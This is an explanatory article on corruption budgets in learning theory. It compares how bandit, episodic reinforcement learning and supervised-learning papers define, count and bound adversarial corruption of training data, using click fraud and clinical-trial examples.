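# Corruption budgets in learning theory: how adversarial changes to training data are defined, counted and compared with real data poisoning

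## What a corruption budget is and why one is needed

A corruption budget is a stated limit on how much of a learning algorithm's data an adversary may change. Learning theorists prove that an algorithm still learns, or that its losses are bounded, if the changes stay within this limit. The idea matters wherever data come from unvetted people or machines, as in online advertising, the leading example in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018).

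An advertising platform earns money when a visitor clicks on an ad. For every page view it picks one ad to show, without knowing in advance how often people click on each. If it always shows the ad that has done best so far, it may never find out that another is better, but if it keeps trying the others, it gives up revenue. Suppose an advertiser uses a botnet to make searches that bring up a rival's ad, and the bots never click on it. The platform concludes from its records that hardly anybody wants the ad and stops showing it.

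The learner here is the platform's algorithm, the clean data are the clicks it would have recorded without bots, and the adversary is whoever runs the botnet. The corruption budget is the limit the analyst sets on the bots' interference, such as at most 5,000 faked page views in a million. The actual interference in a given month, called the realised corruption, can be well below the budget.

An adversary in this sense can represent corruption that nobody intended. Lykouris and his co-authors also mention construction next door that temporarily makes a restaurant less pleasant, and older work covered errors from faulty teachers and failing transmission equipment. Analysts assume the worst case because such errors follow no pattern that anyone could specify in advance, and a proof that holds against sabotage also holds against accidental corruption of the same size.

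Corruption budgets concern the data an algorithm learns from. Inputs altered at test time, such as a doctored image shown to a trained classifier, do not change the model, and a separate body of theory covers them.

### Samples, bandits and episodes

Theorists state budgets in three main settings. The oldest is supervised learning, in which the learner receives labeled examples and must produce a rule that labels new examples correctly. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies a version in which an unknown concept divides all possible instances into positive and negative ones. The learner draws random examples of each kind and must, with high probability, output a rule whose error on each kind is below a chosen threshold. An adversary supplies some of the examples.

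The advertising case is a multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know. For the platform, a round is a page view, an arm is an ad, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always playing the best arm. If one ad draws clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, each showing of the worse ad loses 0.02 clicks on average, and 10,000 showings lose 200. On clean data, good algorithms keep regret growing only as the logarithm of T. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the learner keeps making the same mistake forever.

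A small amount of corruption can push a standard algorithm from logarithmic regret to regret proportional to T. Active arm elimination, for example, shows the ads in turn and keeps a running average and a confidence interval for each. Once one ad's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm drops that ad permanently. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can get the best ad dropped by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds. If T is a million, its natural logarithm is about 14, so even after multiplying by a constant that depends on how different the ads are, the bots need only a small fraction of the traffic.

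Theorists use the episodic Markov decision process to model sequences of decisions in which each affects the next. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, earns a reward and moves at random to a new state, with probabilities (the transitions) that depend on the current state and the action. An episode ends after H steps and the process restarts, so K episodes contain T = KH steps. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the difference in value between the best policy and the one the learner used. In a clinical trial, for example, each patient could be an episode, each visit a step, the patient's condition the state and the prescribed dose the action. A patient who skips pills without reporting it corrupts the transitions, because the recorded dose did not produce the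 recorded change in condition. The bandit is the special case with a single state.

In bandits and in this kind of episodic learning, the data are online, meaning that the learner's choices determine what data it receives. This helps the adversary, because a learner that wrongly stops showing an ad also stops collecting the clicks that would correct the error. Offline data are a fixed set gathered earlier, such as a file of labelled examples or a log of past episodes. The adversary alters this set before learning begins, and the learner cannot collect more.

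### Why there has to be a limit

Without a limit on corruption, no algorithm can succeed. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) show this in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each round the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads. Whichever arm the learner plays, it sees 0 or 1 with equal chance, so it cannot tell which arm is better.

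In one possible world arm A is the good one, and in another arm B is. The swapping makes the learner's observations fair coin tosses in both worlds, so its behaviour is statistically the same in both. If it plays arm A in N of the T rounds on average, it loses T − N in the first world and N in the second. These losses add up to T, so the learner loses at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. More computing power does not help, and neither does a longer run, because the extra rounds carry no information about which arm is good.

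The adversary in this example swaps rewards in half the rounds. Each swap uses 1 unit of budget, so it uses T/2 on average. With a smaller budget, it can do the same in only the first 2C rounds, which uses C on average and makes the learner lose at least C in one of the two worlds. This works for every C up to T/2, even if the learner knows C. For a platform with a million page views and a budget of 1,000, the unavoidable loss is about a thousand clicks, or 0.1% of the total. With a budget of 500,000, it is half the total. A budget in a theorem therefore rules out the hopeless case and sets the scale of the loss that even the best algorithm must accept.

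Supervised learning has the same barrier. Kearns and Li observe that if half of the examples are errors, the labels amount to fair coin tosses and no algorithm can learn from them, however long it runs. Their model therefore allows only error rates below one half. The tolerable rate can be far lower. Leslie Valiant, who began this line of work, suspected that learning was feasible only when errors were very rare, and some of Kearns and Li's theorems support this.

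A corruption budget is needed even though one branch of bandit theory sets no limit on the adversary, because that branch measures regret on the altered rewards. Its algorithms, of which Exp3 is the best known, keep this regret to the order of √T however the rewards are generated. In the swapping example, the altered rewards are coin tosses for both arms, so neither arm is better and the regret is small, although the platform has lost half of its genuine clicks. Gupta and colleagues explain that such algorithms offset large losses on the clean rounds with large gains on the corrupted ones. They regard this as the wrong measure for click fraud and fake reviews, because nobody cares about doing well on the fakes.

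Whether to score a learner on the altered rewards or the clean ones depends on the application. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does not choose between them, because a fake click may or may not count as a benefit. A platform that is paid for every click and never has to refund one might use the altered rewards. If the learner is scored on clean data, no guarantee is possible without a corruption budget.

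### Where the models come from

Gupta and his co-authors trace the concern about corrupted data to robust statistics and to Peter Huber, who in 1964 supposed that a fraction ε of a set of measurements came from an unknown contaminating source and asked which estimates would remain reliable. Valiant introduced a similar idea to learning theory in 1985. In his model, each example has a fixed probability of being an error, and an adversary with unlimited computing power may choose what the error is. Kearns and Li, in work first published in 1988, asked how high that probability could go before every algorithm failed.

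These models limit the adversary to a share of the samples. The 2018 bandit model instead limits the total corruption, summed over rounds. Lykouris and colleagues designed it for a different purpose. Bandit theory had algorithms for purely random rewards and for purely adversarial ones, and they wanted guarantees that worsen gradually between the two. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extended the model to episodes, where the adversary can falsify transitions as well as rewards. Other researchers applied it to dynamic pricing and product rankings. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses the same kind of total for fake clicks on ranked lists.

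### Five choices that fix a threat model

A claim that an algorithm "tolerates corruption C" means little until its author has settled five things:

- what the budget counts;
- how large a single change may be;
- how the changes add up;
- what the adversary sees before it acts;
- whether the learner knows the budget.

Three of the models above settle them as follows.

| Choice | Bandit model of 2018 (Lykouris and colleagues) | Episodic model of 2019 (Lykouris and colleagues) | Malicious errors (Kearns and Li) |
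|---|---|---|---|
| What the budget counts | Changes to rewards, round by round | Episodes | Examples |
| Size of one change | Any, as long as the reward stays between 0 and 1 | Any rewards and transitions for that episode | Any example whatever |
| How changes add up | Sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm | Number of corrupted episodes | Probability of an error at each draw |
| What the adversary sees | The past, the current rewards and the learner's probabilities, but not the arm it draws | The past and the learner's policy for the coming episode | The target concept, the distributions and the learner's internal state |
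| Does the learner know the budget? | No | No | It has an upper bound on the rate |

Papers use the letter C for different measures of corruption. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) explicitly follows the 2018 bandit model but defines C as the number of rounds that the adversary may corrupt, regardless of the size of the changes. Before using one paper's value of C in another paper's theorem, a reader needs to check that both papers measure corruption in the same unit.

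A model's adversary can also have different information from a real attacker. In the 2018 model, the adversary sets the altered reward of every ad before the platform randomly picks one to show. A real bot loads the page, sees the ad and then decides whether to click. In the 2020 linear-bandit paper, the adversary observes the learner's action before corrupting the reward, which seems more realistic for click fraud.

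Whether the learner knows the budget affects both the algorithm and its regret guarantee. If the platform knows C, it can make active arm elimination robust to corruption by widening the interval around each ad's average by C/n, where n is the number of times it has shown the ad. The average could not move further than this even if every corrupted click fell on that ad. However, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme note that the regret guarantee then stays proportional to C even when no corruption occurs.

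Their solution is to run several copies of the elimination procedure in parallel and use the more cautious copies less often. A copy that the platform consults in one round out of every C encounters at most one unit of corruption on average, so its data are nearly clean. When that copy drops an ad, the faster copies drop it too. The platform doesn't need to know C to run this scheme, and the guarantee depends on the corruption that actually occurred. This kind of theorem is more useful to a platform that cannot count bots in advance, though using it to calculate the number of lost clicks still requires an estimate of how much corruption the bots caused.

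## What to count: rounds, episodes, steps or size of change

Suppose investigators in a clinical trial of 10,000 patients find 300 tampered records. They could report the share of patients affected, the number of visits affected, or the total size of the changes to recorded outcomes. Theorists have a formal corruption level for each of these, and the totals for a single attack can differ by a factor of 100, so anyone setting a budget has to choose the unit first.

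### Rounds, by the largest change to any arm

In the 2018 bandit model of Lykouris and colleagues, each arm a has a clean reward r_t(a) in round t, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The adversary may replace it with another value r′_t(a) in the same range. The total corruption is

C = Σ_t max_a |r′_t(a) − r_t(a)|.

Total corruption is the sum, over all T rounds, of the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward in each round. If bots would suppress a click on any of three ads in one page view, that round adds 1 to the total, not 3. It adds 1 even if the platform shows a fourth ad and records an honest result. Lowering a restaurant's rating by a tenth of the scale adds 0.1.

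Each round adds at most 1 to C, so C can't exceed the number of corrupted rounds. Gupta and colleagues first describe C informally as that number, then define it as the sum, which covers more attacks. With C = 100, an adversary can change 100 rounds by 1 each or 10,000 rounds by 0.01 each.

The cap of 1 per round loses little generality, even though a real attacker could write any number into a log. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner can clip an implausible reward to the edge of the normal range before using it. This works even when the noise has no fixed bounds, because a reward far outside the usual range is almost certainly corrupt.

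A limit on the sum also lets the adversary choose when to act, so it can put all its corruption in the opening rounds. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model in which corrupted steps may never exceed a fixed fraction of the steps so far. If that fraction is 1%, the adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 99 rounds, which matter most to an algorithm that drops arms early.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) applies the 2018 definition to linear bandits, where each action is a list of numerical features and its average loss is a weighted sum of them, with weights unknown to the learner. The adversary shifts the weights in each round, and C is any number at least as large as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest resulting change in any action's average loss. The unit is the same as before, but the set of attacks is narrower, because shifting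 the weights changes the losses of similar actions by similar amounts. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary change each action's reward independently, so its model also covers a botnet that targets one ad and leaves similar ads alone.

Papers also differ in whether they measure the change to the reward actually drawn, as the 2018 model does, or the change to its average, as Wei and colleagues do. If 5% of visitors click an ad and bots erase every click, the drawn reward changes by 1 on about one page view in 20, while the average reward changes by 0.05 on every page view. Over a million page views, both total about 50,000.

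### Episodes and steps

For sequences of decisions, Lykouris and colleagues count episodes. They set c_k = 1 if the adversary replaced the decision process in episode k and c_k = 0 if it did not, and define

C = Σ_k c_k.

In a corrupted episode, the adversary can choose any rewards and transitions at each of the H steps. Changing a single reward by one thousandth uses as much of the budget as rewriting the whole episode.

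Counting corrupted episodes suits attacks that affect whole episodes, such as when a patient invents every entry in a diary. It works badly for small errors that occur everywhere. If a faulty sensor lowers every reward by 0.001, a 20-step episode loses only 0.02 in reward, but all 10,000 episodes count as corrupted, and a guarantee that weakens as C grows becomes worthless.

Lykouris and colleagues discuss a related, later model that counts how often the decision process switches. An isolated corrupted episode causes two switches, one into the altered process and one back. So 300 corrupted episodes cause up to 600 switches if they are scattered through the data, but only two if they form one block with the same alteration throughout. This makes the switch count the better unit for a fault that starts on one day and ends on another.

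Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no count with the size of the change at each step. They keep one account for rewards and another for transitions:

c_k^r = Σ_h max_{s,a} |R_k(s,a,h) − R(s,a)|

c_k^p = Σ_h max_{s,a} ‖P_k(·|s,a,h) − P(·|s,a)‖₁

Here R(s,a) and P(·|s,a) are the clean reward and next-state probabilities when the learner takes action a in state s, and R_k and P_k are what the adversary replaces them with at step h of episode k. Each episode's corruption is the largest change at each step, over all states and actions, summed over the H steps. Every episode begins in the same state, so only the action varies at the first step. Summing over episodes gives the totals C^r for rewards and C^p for transitions.

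The double bars stand for the L1 distance, which adds up the size of the change in probability over all possible next states. Suppose a dose improves a patient's condition with probability 0.7 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.3. If the patient secretly skips some pills, both probabilities might become 0.5. Each has then changed by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. The maximum distance is 2, which occurs when the adversary sends the patient only to states that were impossible before.

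With rewards between 0 and 1, corruption in one episode can add from 0 to H to the reward total and from 0 to 2H to the transition total. The faulty sensor adds 0.02 per episode, or 200 over the whole trial, out of a possible 200,000. Chen and colleagues keep the two totals separate because corrupted transitions cause most of the difficulty in reinforcement learning.

A budget that is small when counted in episodes can be large when measured by total change, and vice versa. If the limit is 30 corrupted episodes of 20 steps each, the adversary can change rewards by a total of 600 and transitions by 1,200. If the limit is 30 units of total reward change, the adversary can change the reward by 0.003 at one step in each of 10,000 episodes, so every episode counts as corrupted.

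Taking the maximum over states and actions also counts changes to states and actions that never occur in the data. Suppose an attacker falsifies the outcome of giving a high dose to a critically ill patient, and no patient in the trial is ever critically ill. The attack leaves the learner's data unchanged, but the sum still includes the full size of the falsification for every episode in which it was in place.

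### Changes to a one-step backup

Many reinforcement learning algorithms need rewards and transitions only for one purpose, which is to estimate how much reward an action eventually leads to. They do this by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the next state, a calculation called a one-step backup. The rule that performs it is the Bellman operator, written 𝒯:

(𝒯V)(s,a) = σ(s,a) + the average of V(s′) over next states s′,

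where σ(s,a) is the average immediate reward and V(s′) is the reward expected from state s′ onwards. Wei and colleagues measure how far the adversary moves the result of this calculation. For episode k they define

c_k = H · max_{s,a} max_V |(𝒯V)(s,a) − (𝒯_k V)(s,a)|,

where 𝒯_k uses the altered rewards and transitions and V may be any function with values between 0 and 1. They scale rewards so that each step pays between 0 and 1/H, and a whole episode therefore pays at most 1.

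This definition combines changes to rewards and transitions in a single measure. The worst choice of V gives the value 1 to the next states that the adversary made more likely and 0 to the others, or the reverse. The change to the backup then equals the change in reward plus half the L1 distance between the transitions. For the patient who skips pills, the recorded reward is unchanged and half the distance is 0.2, so a 20-step episode counts as 20 × 0.2 = 4. A single episode can count as considerably more than 1, and Wei and colleagues use 2H as an upper limit.

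The factor H comes from the H backups in an episode. Each backup is wrong by at most the largest error, so a policy's value can change by at most H times that error. Thus c_k is always at least as large as the change in any policy's value, and proofs require this bound. But c_k can be much larger than that change, because altering one step gives the same c_k as altering all H steps by the same amount.

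### Counting only what the learner encounters

A budget can count changes only at the states and actions that appear in the data, rather than taking the maximum over all of them. For bandits, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* limits the sum Σ_t |c_t(A_t)|, where A_t is the action the learner took in round t and c_t(A_t) is the change to its reward. Tampering with the reward for an ad that the platform did not show adds nothing to this sum.

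Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, carry the idea over to episodes. They too measure changes to the backup, but only at the state and action that occur at step h of episode k. They write ζ for the budget and require, for each step h separately,

Σ_k ζ_k^h ≤ ζ,

where ζ_k^h is the size of the change at that step. The adversary may therefore spend ζ on the first steps of all episodes, another ζ on the second steps, and so on, for up to Hζ altogether.

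This definition requires the limit to hold for any sequence of states and actions. Read literally, that again means taking the maximum over all of them. But according to a footnote, only the sequence chosen by the algorithm matters when the learner is scored on clean data.

For offline data, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, sum corruption over steps as well as episodes, at the states and actions in the collected data. They rejected measuring the change to each recorded entry (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) because their adversary interferes during data collection, so one altered state changes everything that follows in that episode. If a patient's condition is falsified at the third visit, the doctor prescribes a different dose at the fourth, and the rest of the record differs from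 the clean one. Comparing entries would count all these later differences as corruption, whereas comparing Bellman backups counts only the third visit, because the later visits followed the true probabilities given the patient's state at the time.

The offline paper relates its total ζ to the contamination fraction ε, the share of samples an adversary may replace, by ε = ζ/(nH), where n is the number of episodes. In this formula, each replaced sample counts as one unit of corruption. If each change is only a tenth of a unit, ζ/(nH) is a tenth of the share of samples affected.

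A total based on visited states also depends on the learner. If one algorithm stops showing an ad early and another keeps testing it, the second is exposed to more of the bots' interference, so their totals differ under the same attack. A value of C measured with one algorithm is therefore a poor predictor of the value for its replacement. But an auditor may be able to estimate such a total from logs, whereas the maximum over all actions depends on what the attacker would have done in situations that never arose.

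Liu and colleagues show that counting only the change to the action taken is equivalent to letting the adversary act after seeing that action, while counting the largest change over all actions is equivalent to making the adversary commit before seeing it.

#### Transition measures for learning a model

Some algorithms learn the transition probabilities themselves and then plan with them, an approach called model-based learning. For these, Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, assume that the rewards are known and measure the relative change in probability:

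c_k^h = max_{x′} |P_k(x′|x,a) / P(x′|x,a) − 1|.

Here x and a are the state and action that occurred at step h of episode k, and x′ ranges over the next states possible under the clean probabilities P. The corruption level C is the largest value of Σ_k c_k^h over all steps h. As in the 2022 paper, the limit applies to each step separately.

Relative change counts the same shift in probability as larger when the outcome is rare. If the adversary raises the probability of a side effect from 1% to 2%, the ratio is 2 and the measured corruption is 1. If it raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 51%, with no recovery as the only other outcome, the measured corruption is 0.02. The L1 distance is 0.02 in both cases. The ratio suits the method these algorithms use, maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability, because a few extra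 observations of a rare event can change that choice a lot.

The definition also excludes attacks that produce transitions impossible on clean data, since the ratio would require dividing by zero. Counting corrupted episodes allows such attacks, such as a forged record in which a patient skips from one stage of a disease to another that never follows it.

### Plain sum and root-mean-square

Once each round or episode has a cost c_t, most papers add the costs up. Wei and colleagues also use a second total, the root-mean-square corruption, and define the two as

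C^a = Σ_t c_t and C^r = √(T · Σ_t c_t²).

The first is T times the ordinary average of the costs, and the second is T times their root mean square. An episode counts as one round here, so T is the number of episodes and not the number of steps. The totals satisfy

C^a ≤ C^r ≤ min{√(C^a · T), T · max_t c_t}.

The left-hand inequality holds because a root mean square is never smaller than an average. For the right-hand side, replacing every c_t with the largest one gives T · max_t c_t. The bound √(C^a · T) holds as written only if no c_t exceeds 1, because it relies on c_t² being no larger than c_t. If some c_t exceed 1, the bound becomes √(max_t c_t · C^a · T).

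The root-mean-square total equals the sum when corruption is spread evenly over the rounds, and exceeds it by more as the corruption becomes concentrated. If 30 units of corruption are spread evenly over 10,000 rounds, at 0.003 per round, both totals are 30. If the same 30 units fall on 30 rounds, at 1 per round, the root-mean-square total is about 548, the most that the inequality allows. For the bots that erase every click on an ad, the sum was about 50,000 on both drawn rewards and averages, but the root-mean-square total is 50,000 on averages and roughly 224,000 on drawn rewards.

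Wei and colleagues introduced the second total, C^r, partly to connect with research on misspecification, in which nobody attacks but the learner's model is slightly wrong in every round, for example because it assumes a straight line when the true relationship is slightly curved. Results on misspecification usually depend on T times the largest error, which is an upper limit on C^r. Also, for some kinds of algorithm, Wei and colleagues could prove guarantees only in terms of C^r.

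The symbol C^r means different things in different papers. Chen and colleagues use it for the sum of reward corruption, with r for reward, while Wei and colleagues use it for the root-mean-square total of reward and transition corruption together. In their 2022 paper, Ye and colleagues write ζ^r for a root-mean-square total.

A measure of corruption can use a sum or a root mean square, and it can count changes to all actions or only to the one taken. These choices are separate, and Liu and colleagues list the combinations that appear in work on linear bandits. Suppose a site recommends restaurants over 10,000 rounds, and an adversary lowers one restaurant's average rating by 0.5 in 400 of them. The site recommends that restaurant in 100 of those 400 rounds. Here e_t(a) is the size of the change to action a in round t, and a_t is the action taken.

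| What goes into the total | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, action taken | Σ_t e_t(a_t) | 50 |
| Sum, largest over actions | Σ_t max_a e_t(a) | 200 |
| Root mean square, action taken | √(T · Σ_t e_t(a_t)²) | 500 |
| Root mean square, largest over actions | √(T · Σ_t max_a e_t(a)²) | 1,000 |
| T times the largest single change | T · max_{t,a} e_t(a) | 5,000 |

The first total is always the smallest and the last is always the largest, but the second and third, here 200 and 500, can come in either order. If the adversary altered the rating in all 10,000 rounds and the site still recommended the restaurant in only 100, the second row would rise to 5,000 while the third stayed at 500.

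A smaller total can give a worse guarantee. The elimination algorithm of Liu and colleagues takes as input either d times the first total or √d times the second, where d is the number of features describing an action. This input determines how much the corruption adds to the regret. With d = 25, the first option gives 25 × 50 = 1,250 and the second gives 5 × 200 = 1,000, so the second total leads to the better bound even though it is four times as large.

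This advantage requires a learner that chooses at random. If the adversary can predict the next recommendation, it only needs to alter that one restaurant's rating, and the first two totals become equal.

### One ledger under several measures

The clinical trial at the start of this section has 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, or 200,000 steps in all, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. An adversary lowers the reward by 0.1 at one step in each of 300 episodes, whatever the state and action, and leaves the transitions unchanged. In a heavier version, the adversary lowers the reward by 0.1 at all 20 steps of the same 300 episodes.

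| Measure | One step altered | All 20 steps altered |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 300 (3%) | 300 (3%) |
| Corrupted steps | 300 (0.15%) | 6,000 (3%) |
| Summed size, rewards in [0, 1] | 30 | 600 |
| Summed size, rewards scaled to [0, 1/20] | 1.5 | 30 |
| H times the largest backup change, rewards scaled to [0, 1/20] | 30 | 30 |
| Root mean square of the episode sums, rewards in [0, 1] | 173 | 3,464 |

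The episode count is the same for both attacks, although the second removes 20 times as much reward. The summed size differs because each altered episode loses 0.1 in the first attack and 2 in the second. The root-mean-square figures use the same losses: √(10,000 × 300 × 0.1²) is about 173 and √(10,000 × 300 × 2²) is about 3,464. The second figure is larger than √(600 × 10,000), or about 2,449, which would be the inequality's upper limit if no episode lost more than 1.

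In the first column, the summed size and the backup measure both come to 30, but only by coincidence. The summed size is in the original units, where an episode's total reward can reach 20. The backup measure uses units in which that total is at most 1, so the reduction of 0.1 becomes 0.005, and multiplying by H = 20 brings it back to 0.1. In the same scaled units, the summed size is only 1.5. The backup measure is 20 times larger because it counts one altered step as if all 20 had been altered.

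When the adversary alters all 20 steps, the summed size of 600 becomes 30 after scaling, which equals the backup measure. Scaling therefore makes the two measures agree when the corruption is even within each episode, but makes them differ when it falls on a single step. Dividing rewards by H changes the numerical value of the budget but, as Wei and colleagues remark, does not make the learning problem any easier or harder.

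The definitions in the two earlier papers by Ye and colleagues also assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Their figures depend on whether the corruption limit applies to each step separately or to all steps together. The offline definition adds up the changes across all steps, which gives 1.5 for the lighter attack and 30 for the heavier one. The 2022 definition totals the changes at each step separately and limits the largest total. It gives 1.5 for both attacks if the lighter one always hits the same step, since that step then receives 300 changes of 0.005. If the lighter attack is spread evenly over the 20 steps, each step receives 15 changes and the 2022 figure falls to 0.075.

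Scaling the rewards does not affect corrupted transitions, which are already probabilities. Suppose the adversary leaves the rewards alone but, at one step in each of the 300 episodes, moves a probability of 0.1 from one next state to another. The L1 distance is 0.2, so the total under Chen and colleagues' transition measure is 300 × 0.2 = 60. The backup measure gives 300 × 20 × 0.1 = 600, compared with 30 for the reward change of the same nominal size. It is larger for the transition change because a false reward at one step affects only a twentieth of the episode's possible reward, while a patient sent to the wrong state may lose all the reward available in the rest of the episode.

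The meaning of T also needs checking. Lykouris and colleagues use it for the number of steps in their episodic paper, while the other papers mentioned here use it for the number of episodes. Entering 200,000 steps instead of 10,000 episodes in the root-mean-square formula would raise the result for the lighter attack from 173 to about 775, although the attack is the same.

The table assumes that the adversary alters the reward for every state and action. It might instead alter the reward for only one state-action pair, which the learner visits in 60 of the 300 episodes. The summed size is then still 30 if it uses the largest change over all states and actions in each episode, but it falls to 6 if it includes only the pairs the learner visits.

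### A limit on every run or a total known afterwards

An adversary that reacts to the rewards and the learner's choices can use a different amount of corruption in each run, because the rewards are random and the choices may be too. The 2018 definition by Lykouris and colleagues requires total corruption to be at most C in every possible run.

Gupta and colleagues set no such limit. Their C is the realised corruption, a random quantity that depends on the rewards drawn and the learner's choices. Their main guarantee holds with high probability and depends on the realised value of C. A second version, for average regret, uses the average of C.

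The coin-tossing adversary from the previous section, active in the first 2C rounds, uses a budget of C on average but up to 2C in a run with many heads. It therefore satisfies a limit of C on the average but not a limit of C on every run. It could satisfy the stricter limit by tossing the coin in only the first C rounds, but the loss it can force would then be C/2 instead of C.

The gap can be far wider for attacks that are rare and large. Suppose a botnet fakes 50,000 page views in one month out of 100 and none in the others, so the realised corruption in any month is either 50,000 or 0. The average is 500 a month, but a limit that holds in every run has to be 50,000. If the platform reported only the average, its managers would not know that a single month could bring 50,000 fake views.

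In the episodic model, C is also random, and its value is not fixed until the last episode. Even then, C remains unknown to the learner, which never observes the clean decision process or the adversary's choices.

Other papers treat C as a declared limit that the learner receives in advance. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) assumes that the learner knows C, the set of actions and the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues make the same assumption, and their elimination algorithm uses C to set how far an action's estimated reward must fall behind the best one before it drops that action. If the platform sets C to 500 and the botnet then fakes 50,000 page views, the theorem does not apply to that month.

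## What the adversary sees before it acts

An adversary can do much more damage with the same budget if it sees the learner's action before deciding whether to corrupt anything. A weak adversary fixes its corruption of every action before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary chooses its corruption after seeing the action. Two theorems that both allow a total corruption of 1,000 may therefore cover very different attacks.

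Lykouris and colleagues (2018) model a bandit problem with a weak adversary, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) study the same problem with a strong one in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*.

| Step | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner sets a probability for each arm | The learner picks an arm |
| 2 | Every arm generates a clean reward | The chosen arm generates a clean reward |
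| 3 | The adversary sees all these rewards and fixes an altered reward for every arm | The adversary sees the arm and its clean reward, then chooses the altered reward |
| 4 | The learner draws an arm and sees its altered reward | The learner sees the altered reward |

The weak adversary lacks only the outcome of the current draw. Some strong adversaries know more than the minimum given in the table. For example, the adversary in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* also knows the true reward weights and the random noise in the current reward.

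Click bots fit the strong model. So does the malicious user in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), who sees a site's recommendation before leaving false feedback. Construction work next to a restaurant fits the weak model, because it makes a visit less pleasant whether or not the site recommends the restaurant that day.

Papers use different names for these adversaries. Wang and colleagues call the adversary in the left-hand column "medium" and use "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour. They also use "corruption" only for changes made before the draw and call later changes "attacks".

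### Why waiting saves budget

Wang and colleagues describe a simple attack that lowers the best arm's reward below the runner-up's whenever the learner plays the best arm. On the advertising platform, suppose the better ad draws clicks from 5% of visitors, and the deceived algorithm shows it only 200 times in a million page views. Bots that can see the page need to erase only the clicks from those 200 showings, about 10. Bots that commit before the platform picks an ad must plan to erase every click the better ad would have received, about 50,000, even though the platform receives the same data in both cases.

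The advantage of seeing the learner's choice first grows with the number of arms. Suppose one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and a strong adversary changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner plays the good arm. The learner sees only zeros, so it cannot tell which arm is good. Over KC rounds, it must play some arm at most C times on average. Suppose that arm is the good one. On average, the adversary then hides it for all KC rounds with a total change of at most C, and the learner loses at least (K − 1)C in reward. A weak adversary would have to change the good arm's reward by 1 in every round, for a total of KC.

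Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor of K. If the game lasts longer than KC rounds, a strong adversary with budget C can make any learner lose on the order of KC. Against a weak adversary, the extra loss is on the order of C. With 20 ads and a budget of 1,000, and ignoring constants, the learner loses roughly 20,000 clicks to the strong adversary and 1,000 to the weak one. These figures assume that the learner is given the budget, and the gap is wider if it is not.

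The order of events also determines which defences work. Widening each arm's confidence interval by C/n protects against both adversaries, because the limit on how far corruption can move the average is the same in either order. The parallel copies used by Lykouris and his co-authors and the later algorithm of Gupta and colleagues rely instead on playing arms at random, so that the adversary cannot tell which arm its corruption will affect. According to Wang and colleagues, this protection disappears if the adversary sees the chosen arm before it acts.

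### Seeing the policy or each action in an episode

Chen and colleagues classify adversaries by whether they see the policy that the learner has chosen for an episode before deciding how to corrupt it. A "non-cheated" adversary decides without seeing the policy, though it may know the learner's general strategy and the history of past episodes. A "cheated" adversary first sees the chosen policy, or even the state and action at each step. In the clinical trial, a miscalibrated instrument would be non-cheated, while a patient who learns the prescribed dose and then decides whether to misreport the result would be cheated.

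Chen and her co-authors give a different algorithm and a different guarantee for each case. With C^r for total reward corruption, C^p for total transition corruption and T for the number of episodes, the regret bounds are of the order of

√T + (1 + C^p)(C^p + C^r) for the non-cheated adversary,

√T + (C^p + C^r)² for the cheated adversary,

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the numbers of states, actions and steps. In the first bound, a smaller term can replace √T when the best policy is clearly better than the others.

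The two bounds differ greatly for corrupted rewards but hardly at all for corrupted transitions. If the adversary applies 100 units of corruption to rewards and none to transitions, the corruption term is 100 in the non-cheated case and 10,000 in the cheated case. If it applies all 100 units to transitions instead, the terms are 10,100 and 10,000. Both results are upper bounds on regret, so they do not prove that a cheated adversary can cause 100 times more damage through rewards. Still, a user of the non-cheated theorem should check whether anyone who can falsify rewards also sees the policy.

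### Two measures for the two adversaries

Liu and colleagues match each adversary with one of the totals from the restaurant example. With e_t(a) again standing for the change to action a in round t, and a_t for the action taken, the two totals are

C_∞ = Σ_t max_a |e_t(a)| (the weak measure),

C = Σ_t |e_t(a_t)| (the strong measure).

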